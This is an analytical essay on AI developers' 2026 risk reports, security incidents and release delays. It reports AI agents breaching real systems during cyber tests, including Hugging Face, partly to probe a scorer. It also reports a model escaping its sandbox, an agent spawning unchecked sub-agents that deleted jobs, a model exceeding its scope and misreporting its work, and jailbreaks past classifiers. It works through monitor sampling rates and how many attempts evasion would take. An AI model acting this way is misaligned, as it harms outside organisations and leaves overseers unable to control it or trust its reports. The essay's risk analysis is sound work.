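On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced further security work and a delay in training its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's measures as first steps towards following the rules he proposes for the industry.

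Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, to make the weights and the technology behind them harder to steal. The company plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its "algorithmic secrets", the methods that make its training effective. This addresses the problem that a limit on outgoing data can't protect a method that fits in a short text. It could also make everyday research more awkward, since many more people work with methods than with weights. The announcement doesn't specify a RAND level or any new class of attacker that the clusters should stop.

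Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The blog post *AI thinks different* quotes him as saying that the total is "representative of what AI-driven vulnerability discovery is finding across the industry". The post agrees that the number isn't unusual, and says that other companies have found more with Mythos.

The number of flaws found is a poor guide to the chance of theft. Most could be outdated software on unimportant machines, or a few could lead straight to the weights. The number also doesn't show how many flaws remain, but two independent searches could provide a rough estimate. If one search found 1,000 flaws, another found 900, and 600 appeared in both, the estimated total would be 1,000 × 900 / 600 = 1,500. Together the searches would have found 1,300, leaving about 200. The estimate would be too low if both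 searches tended to miss the same kinds of flaw, which is likely if they used the same model.

The repairs also cast some doubt on earlier ratings. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of weapons as "very low but not negligible", partly because of its controls against theft. Many of the 18,000 issues were probably present then, so Anthropic may have been less secure than it believed, though it is more secure now. Attackers with an equally capable model could have found the same flaws, so how quickly Anthropic fixes them matters as much as how many it fixes.

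EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that, in addition to the internal issues, Anthropic identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and that 629 of these vulnerabilities, or about 12%, were confirmed as patched. Outsiders can check many of these repairs because the code is public, but they can't check the internal ones. The low share also shows that repairs can take much longer when the finder doesn't control the software.

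Anthropic also depends on outside software, and is trying to replace some of it with its own, which Claude helps it write faster. This reduces the risk that an attacker will get into the company by tampering with a supplier's code. But new code has new flaws, and fewer outsiders will examine it. Anthropic's February report also lists hidden backdoors written by a misaligned model as one way Claude could cause harm. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's security software, the company has to check that code more carefully, using methods that don't depend on Claude.

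## Security failures and incidents, and the ratings they changed

In August 2026, Anthropic corrected a risk rating it had published six months earlier, after discovering that one of the safeguards the rating relied on had not been running on part of its own systems.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The classifiers did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to produce training data. The gap lasted until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article on the company's August risk report. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms during that time and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people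 could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate fixed answers.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached the staff who review suspicious traffic. They would have seen no alarms from these platforms whether or not anyone had tried to misuse the models.

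Anthropic had relied on outside vendors to vet the contractors they supplied. According to the August report, many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people who want to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer paid to attack a model's safeguards.

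Anthropic's studies of its classifiers could not have revealed the gap, because the testers spent thousands of hours attacking classifiers that were running, and none were running for contractors on these platforms. thezvi concludes that if someone claims to have got past the classifiers, there is a good chance they found a route the classifiers didn't cover and didn't need a jailbreak.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through the platforms and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of the conversations could have served either a harmless or a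 harmful purpose. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

The review handles the 62 transcripts well but the red-teaming ones less well, because Anthropic thinks an attacker could have used a red-teaming job as cover. If staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts and found nothing concerning, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 35 of them were concerning. Reading the remaining 348 would have been a modest amount of work. The review also relied on Sonnet 5 to recognise dangerous requests, so it might have missed someone who split a project into innocent-looking questions.

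Most of the conversations were short, which Anthropic finds somewhat reassuring. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a model would have to help someone repeatedly over several weeks to make a real difference to a weapons project. thezvi disagrees, because an attacker may be stuck on a single step that one good answer might solve. Conversation length is also a poor measure of how much help was available. The contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, so many of them probably had plenty of access in total even if each conversation was brief.

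### Which rating Anthropic corrected

The February report rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. Anthropic now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has revised its assessment of the February risk to low. The August report also raised the rating for misalignment from very low to low, but that change is a new judgement about current models, which Anthropic made for different reasons.

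It makes sense to correct the weapons rating even though the review found no misuse, because a rating estimates how likely harm was, and the most likely outcome under either "low" or "very low" is no harm. In the earlier example, a hosted model's safeguards let through 2 of 100 attempts a year, giving 0.02 expected harms. If two of those 100 attempts had gone through an unfiltered platform, each with a 1% chance of success, they would have added another 0.02 and roughly doubled the risk.

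Anthropic also sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which may be the most important result for an assessor. If one safeguard can be off for eleven months without anyone noticing, the assessor should ask how the developer knows that the others are on. One simple check would be a daily test of every route to the model that sends a request the classifier should block and raises an alarm if the model answers.

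### The contractors with an API key

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to another failure on the same platforms. According to The Next Web, some of the vendors' contractors had found a security hole that gave them an API key, which works like a password for programs that send requests to a model. They then used models for purposes outside their jobs. Their access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview, without biological classifiers, for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

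Anthropic's ninety-minute response was fast, but it came after weeks in which the company hadn't noticed the misuse. Risk assessors should therefore measure response time from the start of the misuse. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has a month to fix a failed safeguard before the risk exceeds its limit, so two weeks of unnoticed misuse would use up about half of that time.

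The case also shows that the release of Mythos Preview was less limited than Anthropic intended. For two weeks, contractors whom Anthropic had not vetted had access to the model, along with the partners it had chosen. thezvi thinks it unlikely that the contractors used the model for biological weapons, and worries much more that somebody collected its answers to train another model.

### Cyber tests that reached real systems

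The incidents behind the misalignment rating happened during tests of models' cyberattack capabilities. The best known began on 11 July 2026, when AI agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

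METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The main motive seems to have been to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and METR found less evidence that the agents tried to steal the answers.

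Anthropic began checking its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its findings. A week later it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All three happened in an outside tester's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. A letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, says the earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Models from Meta and Google also caused breaches during outside tests in 2026.

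AISI then ran one cyber challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using several models that it had deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber classifiers were off. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project.

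| Incident | Internet access | Outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluation, July | Closed, but the models got out through an unknown flaw | Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed it, and OpenAI then traced it to its agents |
| Outside tests of Claude, from April | Left open by mistake | Access to the systems of three organisations | Anthropic reviewed old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
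| AISI's 122 runs, July | Given deliberately | 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs | AISI reported it on 4 August |

Of the three cases, the Hugging Face breach is the strongest evidence that a group of models can defeat isolation, because the environment was closed. In the outside tests of Claude, the models didn't have to break out of anything, so those cases provide little evidence about the strength of a sandbox. They provide more evidence about what a model does when it finds itself connected to real systems, but this evidence is ambiguous because the testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

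Besides the models' willingness to do harm, Anthropic suspects "motivated reasoning", in which they explained away signs that the systems were real. By the end of August, it was still investigating how far the models had realised this. If they sincerely believed that everything was simulated, better instructions might prevent much of the problem, but if they recognised real systems and carried on, an assessor should expect similar behaviour in real work.

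AISI's result is the easiest to turn into a rate. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14% if the runs were independent. This rate is an average over different models. Mythos 5 accounts for 17 of the 19 actions, but working out how much more often it misbehaves than GPT-5.6 Sol requires knowing how many runs each model had.

thezvi puts the number of Anthropic evaluation runs with unintended internet access at 141,006. Three breaches in that many runs is about one in 47,000, almost 4,000 times lower than AISI's rate. The same models could easily produce both numbers. Most of the 141,006 runs may never have given a model any reason to use the internet, while AISI repeated one demanding challenge with the internet available throughout. Neither rate can therefore stand in for the chance that a model attacks somebody during ordinary use.

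### A safeguards-off test is also a deployment

When testers run a model with its cyber safeguards off, give it tools and let it act, they are deploying it. Few people have access, as in any limited release, but the protections that normally justify a lower residual risk are missing, so the residual risk is close to the inherent risk unless the test environment is secure. A developer that calls the model "unreleased" may overlook this, as may a government institute that thinks it is only measuring the danger.

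Cyber tests are also more likely than most work to trigger the behaviour that makes a model dangerous to deploy. Anthropic points out that they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. If one run in 47,000 ends in a breach, a trial of 500 runs has only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a programme of 200,000 runs would produce about four breaches. Extra testing before a launch can therefore add risk, even while it reduces the risk from the launch itself.

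Testing models with reduced safeguards should continue, because without it nobody would know what the safeguards have to prevent. But the assessor should give a test the same scrutiny as a release, and ask who runs it, what the model can reach, and who can stop it. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, confirm the block before every evaluation, and monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to make sure each challenge can be solved, because an agent facing an impossible one is more likely to look for a way outside the test.

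According to Anthropic, its large security effort in the spring of 2026 had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The human-feedback platforms were a similar gap. In both cases, a less protected model was running in a setting the company considered part of product development, and outsiders were responsible for much of the security. An assessor who checks only public products and internal uses could miss both. It would be better to start with a list of everyone who can send requests to the model and the safeguards that apply to them.

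It is also unclear who should answer for tests like AISI's, because Anthropic supplied the model and AISI chose to open the internet connection. Anthropic's rating has to cover the behaviour of its models, but the chance of harm also depended on AISI's monitoring and its readiness to end a run. A complete assessment would therefore need evidence from both organisations.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

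Anthropic's misalignment rating covers the risk that a model deliberately uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised this rating from very low to low because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Senior people at the company disagreed about the decision.

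The February and August ratings cover four risks, and accounts differ on the rating for one of them, automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the February rating as very low and finds that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the rating as unchanged at low.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
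|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low, since corrected to low | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low or low, depending on the account | Low, with less confidence |

On 25 June, between the two reports, Anthropic changed the description of alignment risk in the summary of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 system card from "low" to "very low". This only made the summary match the rest of the document. Without knowing that, a reader might think the company had become more confident in June and changed its mind in August.

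The argument behind the August rating is unusually explicit. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on LessWrong, explains how Anthropic divides the risk it covers into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is a product:

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

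Known misalignment certainly occurs, so Anthropic argues that its harm is low and that staff are likely to prevent most of it. Anthropic argues mainly that unknown misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to exist, and claims only that staff would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. It is less confident in ruling out misalignment limited to particular situations, because a rare trigger may never come up in a test.

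Much of this depends on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If the models can't hide misbehaviour, a clean record counts in their favour, but how much depends on how often monitoring would catch a real problem. Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance that a model has a serious hidden fault at 10%. If monitoring would reveal such a fault 90% of the time and finds nothing, that estimate should fall to about 1%. With a 30% detection rate, it should fall only to about 7%.

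The summer's incidents are relevant to that detection rate because Anthropic's monitoring failed to notice three breaches for up to three months. thezvi asks how sure the company can be that it would notice something worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the monitors sampled only 0.2% of the traffic in which all the cyber incidents behind the rating change occurred. Anthropic presents the higher rating as a response to uncertainty, but the incidents also gave it new evidence that the absence of detected incidents was weaker evidence of safety than it had thought.

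Anthropic also argues that a model trying to do serious harm would probably have to try repeatedly and that staff would catch at least one attempt. At a sampling rate of 25%, which applies to certain risky actions by common coding agents, a model would have to make about 11 independent attempts for the monitors to have a 95% chance of examining at least one. At a rate of 0.2%, it would have to make about 1,500. Even an attempt that is examined may go unrecognised, because later filters discard some real problems along with the false alarms. The argument is therefore reasonable for the traffic Anthropic watches most closely but weak for the rest.

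thezvi has a simpler objection to "very low". Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose as low, and this is one part of the total. A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating should be at least low. thezvi leans towards medium, but points out that there seems to be no strict definition of where one level ends and the next begins.

Another objection is that Anthropic's threat model covers deliberate harm but excludes honest mistakes. Much of the damage in the Hugging Face episode was incidental to what the agents were trying to do, and thezvi thinks the assessment should include this kind of harm too. If an agent deletes a hospital's records while trying to get a better test score, the hospital is harmed as much as if the agent had intended it.

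When the report was published, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's runs, and the report's formal coverage had ended on 15 July, before most of the disclosures. Raising the rating anyway was sensible, because a company that waits for a full investigation keeps its lower rating during the months when the risk is most uncertain.

### What "low" can hide

A rating can also stay the same because the company has changed its terms. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. In May 2026, Anthropic changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says that Anthropic's models may give these attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The same finding might have put the models over the old threshold. Anthropic says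 that the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about, but "below the threshold" does not mean the same thing in August as it did in February.

In the August report, according to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group with sufficient resources attempts to make a new weapon at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%. It puts the chance that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 0.2%, or one in 500, for each group. Multiplying the lowest gives one in 200,000. The range is wide because each estimate could be several times too high or too low, and the errors multiply.

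The total also depends on the number of such groups. Anthropic treats a 1-in-50 chance of catastrophe per decade, or about 0.2% a year, as near the high end of estimates. Ten groups at the highest figures would reach that level. thezvi finds several of the ranges too low, especially for accidents, and doubts that the steps Anthropic calls individually unlikely are unlikely; governments have run biological weapons programmes before.

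Even if Anthropic's figures are right, "low" describes only the probability. The company expects such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. In expected damage, a 0.2% yearly chance of that is equivalent to at least a 2% yearly chance of another Covid-19, which few health ministries would call a low risk.

### What misuse reports can show

When someone misuses a hosted model, the provider often has a record of it. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign that had used its models. Investigators can use such records to work out what the attackers asked for, which requests the safeguards blocked, and roughly how much the model helped.

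Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas of harm. It tries to measure uplift by comparing how fast, widely or deeply an attacker could operate with and without AI. Anthropic considers the invention of new exploits a danger, but sees a greater one in AI speeding up the whole cyberattack, which lets a small group do more with fewer resources. These cases are useful evidence for a threat model because they involve people who were trying to cause harm, not paid testers.

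However, the report can't be used to estimate the rate of misuse. Anthropic chose notable cases rather than a representative sample, and a list of detected cases doesn't show how many went undetected. If Anthropic reported twice as many cases next year, misuse might have doubled, or its investigators might have become better at finding it. The uplift estimates also depend on judging what the attackers would have achieved without the model, because logs don't show this.

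Logs also have gaps because Anthropic has agreed not to keep some customers' data. The company wants to keep 30 days of records for its most capable models, partly because it has found attackers using stolen accounts or API keys against the customers who owned them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company caught several of these cases only by comparing many requests over time.

Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its own staff. One employee, whose AI use the company wasn't logging, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company noticed because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent was doing.

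Misuse of models with published weights usually goes unrecorded. Suppose a hosted model attracts 40 serious attempts at misuse and its provider detects half of them, while an open-weight model attracts 200 and outsiders discover 2%. The public record would then show 20 cases for the hosted model and four for the open one. A reader who counted cases would conclude that the open model was five times safer, even though more people had tried to misuse it.

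The absence of reports of misuse of open models is only weak evidence that people use them safely. A large enough attack would probably attract the police or security researchers, who might find traces of the model. But they would be less likely to learn how much the model had helped, or whether the attacker had tried several others first. The absence of reports is stronger evidence for harms that are hard to miss, such as an epidemic, than for harms that resemble ordinary crime.

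### Whether disclosure makes careful companies look worse

Careful companies may end up with the worst records if incidents become public mainly when a company looks for them and publishes what it finds. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, gives this worry some support. It lists Anthropic's August risk report itself as an incident or hazard, so a developer that published no risk report would have avoided the entry. The site warns that such entries are not the OECD's official view.

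Press coverage can also make a disclosed incident sound worse than it was. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that scientific researchers had used the company's models to develop such weapons, and called the September threat report the industry's "first known admission" of this kind. WDBO (2026) described unnamed people attempting to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Attempting research that might lead to a weapon falls far short of developing one, and a company that expects coverage like the Examiner's has a reason to leave similar cases out of future reports.

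An assessor shouldn't give a developer a better rating for disclosing no security gaps. As an invented example, suppose half of all developers have a gap like Anthropic's, and half of those find and disclose it. A quarter of all developers then have an undisclosed gap and half have none, so a developer that has disclosed nothing has a one-in-three chance of having a gap. A developer that has disclosed a gap certainly had one, but has probably closed it. The disclosed gap does suggest that there may be others, but the silent developer could easily be the riskier one today.

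thezvi takes a similar view, having expected mistakes at least as bad and not expected the company to reveal them all. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. But candour about some failures doesn't make the record complete. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, values the Risk Reports for increasing transparency while noting that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

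Anthropic itself published a sign that the record is limited. It gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked whether a draft of the report left out or misrepresented anything. The model wrote that the draft was candid, but that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment, when a less specific account might have been possible. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, but published the report without making all the improvements it thought worthwhile. Because the reviewer was a Claude model judging an assessment of Claude models, its general approval carries less weight than its specific complaints.

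An outside review would help more, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not request one for the August report. The members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic wanted a full timeline of the three breaches, the results of its experiments on what the models had believed, and METR's full findings. They called the company's unwillingness to provide the information they had requested "deeply concerning". Such pressure falls mainly on companies that have already admitted a problem. Requiring every developer to report the same kinds of incident would spread that pressure more fairly and make the records easier to compare.

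Disclosure can also reduce risk at other companies. Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. Anthropic itself began the review that uncovered its three breaches only after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

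## Release decisions and delays, from GPT-2 to late 2026

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It published the weights in four steps, from the smallest version in February to the full one in November, and found no strong evidence of misuse as it monitored the releases. That result is consistent with a successful staged release, but also with a model that was fairly harmless from the start. Bau (2026) recalls wondering whether withholding the model was meaningful.

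In February 2025, Anthropic got a clearer answer from a much shorter delay. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, reports that shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safety staff warned Dario Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, although competitors were also about to launch models and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and the company released it. The extra tests improved the assessment without changing the model. The delays of 2026 were mostly longer because developers needed time to change their safeguards or let others repair their software.

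### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too powerful for public release. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws in internal tests, some of which had survived decades of human review. Anthropic gave access to about 50 vetted cybersecurity partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could start repairs first. An early version had also escaped from a sandbox, reached the internet and emailed the researcher supervising it. Limiting outside access did little to reduce that danger, which had arisen in Anthropic's own tests. Cost may also have contributed to the delay, since Anthropic had described the model as very expensive to run and wanted to make it more efficient before a general release.

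The partners had the model for 63 days before Anthropic released a guarded version of its successor to the public. Winsome Marketing's *Claude Fable 5 Release*, a blog post from the day of that release, says the programme had uncovered more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, though a marketing firm is a weak source for this number. The number of repairs matters more. In the industry data that Landolt and colleagues used, the average repair also takes about 63 days. If the partners found flaws at a steady pace and each open flaw had the same chance of being fixed each day, programmers would have fixed only about 37% of them by the public release. The share was even lower in Anthropic's later figures for open-source software, where only about 12% of the flaws it had identified had a confirmed patch by the end of November.

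Rivals caught up with Mythos Preview before defenders had finished making repairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, matched it in AISI's cyber tests. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but AISI's experts got past one version of them in six hours. Glasswing therefore gave defenders a few weeks in which nobody else had a comparable model, followed by a longer period in which attackers needed some skill to get one. This advantage is still useful, but it is much smaller than the phrase "too powerful for public release" suggests.

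### Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less guarded version, Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of Glasswing partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cyber safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This frustrated users, but it meant that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach something harmless.

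Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department applying export controls to both models. The company now needed permission to give access to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so the public explanation for the order comes largely from the company. The Next Web traced the order to a jailbreak posted on X on 10 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a later and more detailed account, traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit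 the flaw.

Anthropic argued that the reported behaviour added little marginal risk. It gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If these tests are right, the reported behaviour gave attackers almost nothing new. The tests don't rule out that the bypass could have led to something worse, and a government with one alarming report might reasonably want to rule that out before hundreds of millions of people went on using the model. But testers had already spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak and had found none, so the public evidence favours Anthropic's view that a complete shutdown was disproportionate.

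Access to the models was restored in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, as Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports. The department lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

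By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report two further terms from a letter Lutnick sent on 30 June: Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on protocols and standards for future models. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials of serious jailbreaks.

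The dispute was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting one with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The assessment will depend heavily on how the scores are combined. Suppose the Amazon technique scored 0, 1, 3 and 3 on these criteria, each out of 3. Adding the scores gives 7 out of 12, which sounds fairly serious, while multiplying them gives zero. Multiplying seems more accurate here, because a jailbreak that gives users nothing beyond existing tools adds no risk, even if it is easy to find and use.

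The order also affected a competitor, OpenAI, which first offered GPT-5.6 Sol as a preview to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, such an arbitrary process, with unknown standards and contested legal authority, is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer. The order could at least take effect immediately, because Fable 5 was a hosted model.

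### Astra's month of delay

Several of OpenAI's pauses overlapped in the summer of 2026 but had different causes. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used this time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run with tools. OpenAI describes the cost and the delays to its research as "great".

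Astra was not involved in the breach, but its test results caused a further slowdown. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra and was pausing any internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview for similar reasons in April, so OpenAI's decision was new in slowing a model's development as well as its release.

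On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. The definition of Critical refers to "many" such systems, so the rating required some judgement, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

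Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra. The Critical rating didn't rule this out, because OpenAI had spent the month improving the safeguards. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Since Astra let through 8.5% rather than 41%, it would be the riskier model on these attacks only if each success were nearly five times as useful to the attacker. That is possible because Astra is much better at hacking, though OpenAI's separate classifiers should stop some of the requests Astra doesn't refuse.

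OpenAI also tested what the models would do without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra behaved better than Sol in situations like that breach, but it carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in a later AISI test, which showed that it could still misbehave in other kinds of situations.

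OpenAI limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak programme. The general version has extra monitoring that can pause a task when the model seems to exceed its authority, and OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it had held back for longer than the rest, had resumed on 28 August under new security requirements.

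### The model that didn't meet the bar

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation.

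On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about the work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "laziness" than earlier ones, and that Jain described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. Suppose an agent updating a hospital's appointment system finds that it lacks permission for one step. It should ask somebody, but a lazy agent gives up and an overly persistent one finds a way around the restriction. Training that rewards finished tasks can easily push a model from giving up too soon to bypassing restrictions.

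The model's faulty reporting of its work may be the more serious fault for an assessor. A user can undo an unauthorised step if the agent mentions it, but otherwise has to find it in the logs. A developer estimating how often such steps happen also has to find the unreported ones there.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, and gave no sign that it was too capable to release. Waiting for outsiders to patch their software would not have helped, since the fault was in the model. The decision affected customers fairly little, because they could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Accounts differ on whether it was final. CBS News describes a choice not to release the model, while Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* describes a delay.

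### Model 2, which stayed inside

Anthropic's August risk report described an internal model, "Model 2". thezvi quotes the report as calling it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. thezvi suspects that this understates the difference, because Anthropic probably didn't give an internal model the full range of general skills.

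Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which it told Axios was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release. The decision was not based on a judgment that the model was too dangerous. Staff used it "heavily" for programming, agentic work and generating data.

Withholding Model 2 from customers therefore did not remove the risks of theft and of unauthorised actions inside the company. The model may also affect the public even if it is never released, because some of its faults could pass into products if researchers train later models on data it generates. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A rule that applies only at public release would not address any of these problems. Lawfare makes the same criticism of the government's approach, arguing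 that some of the most serious future risks may come from internal use.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

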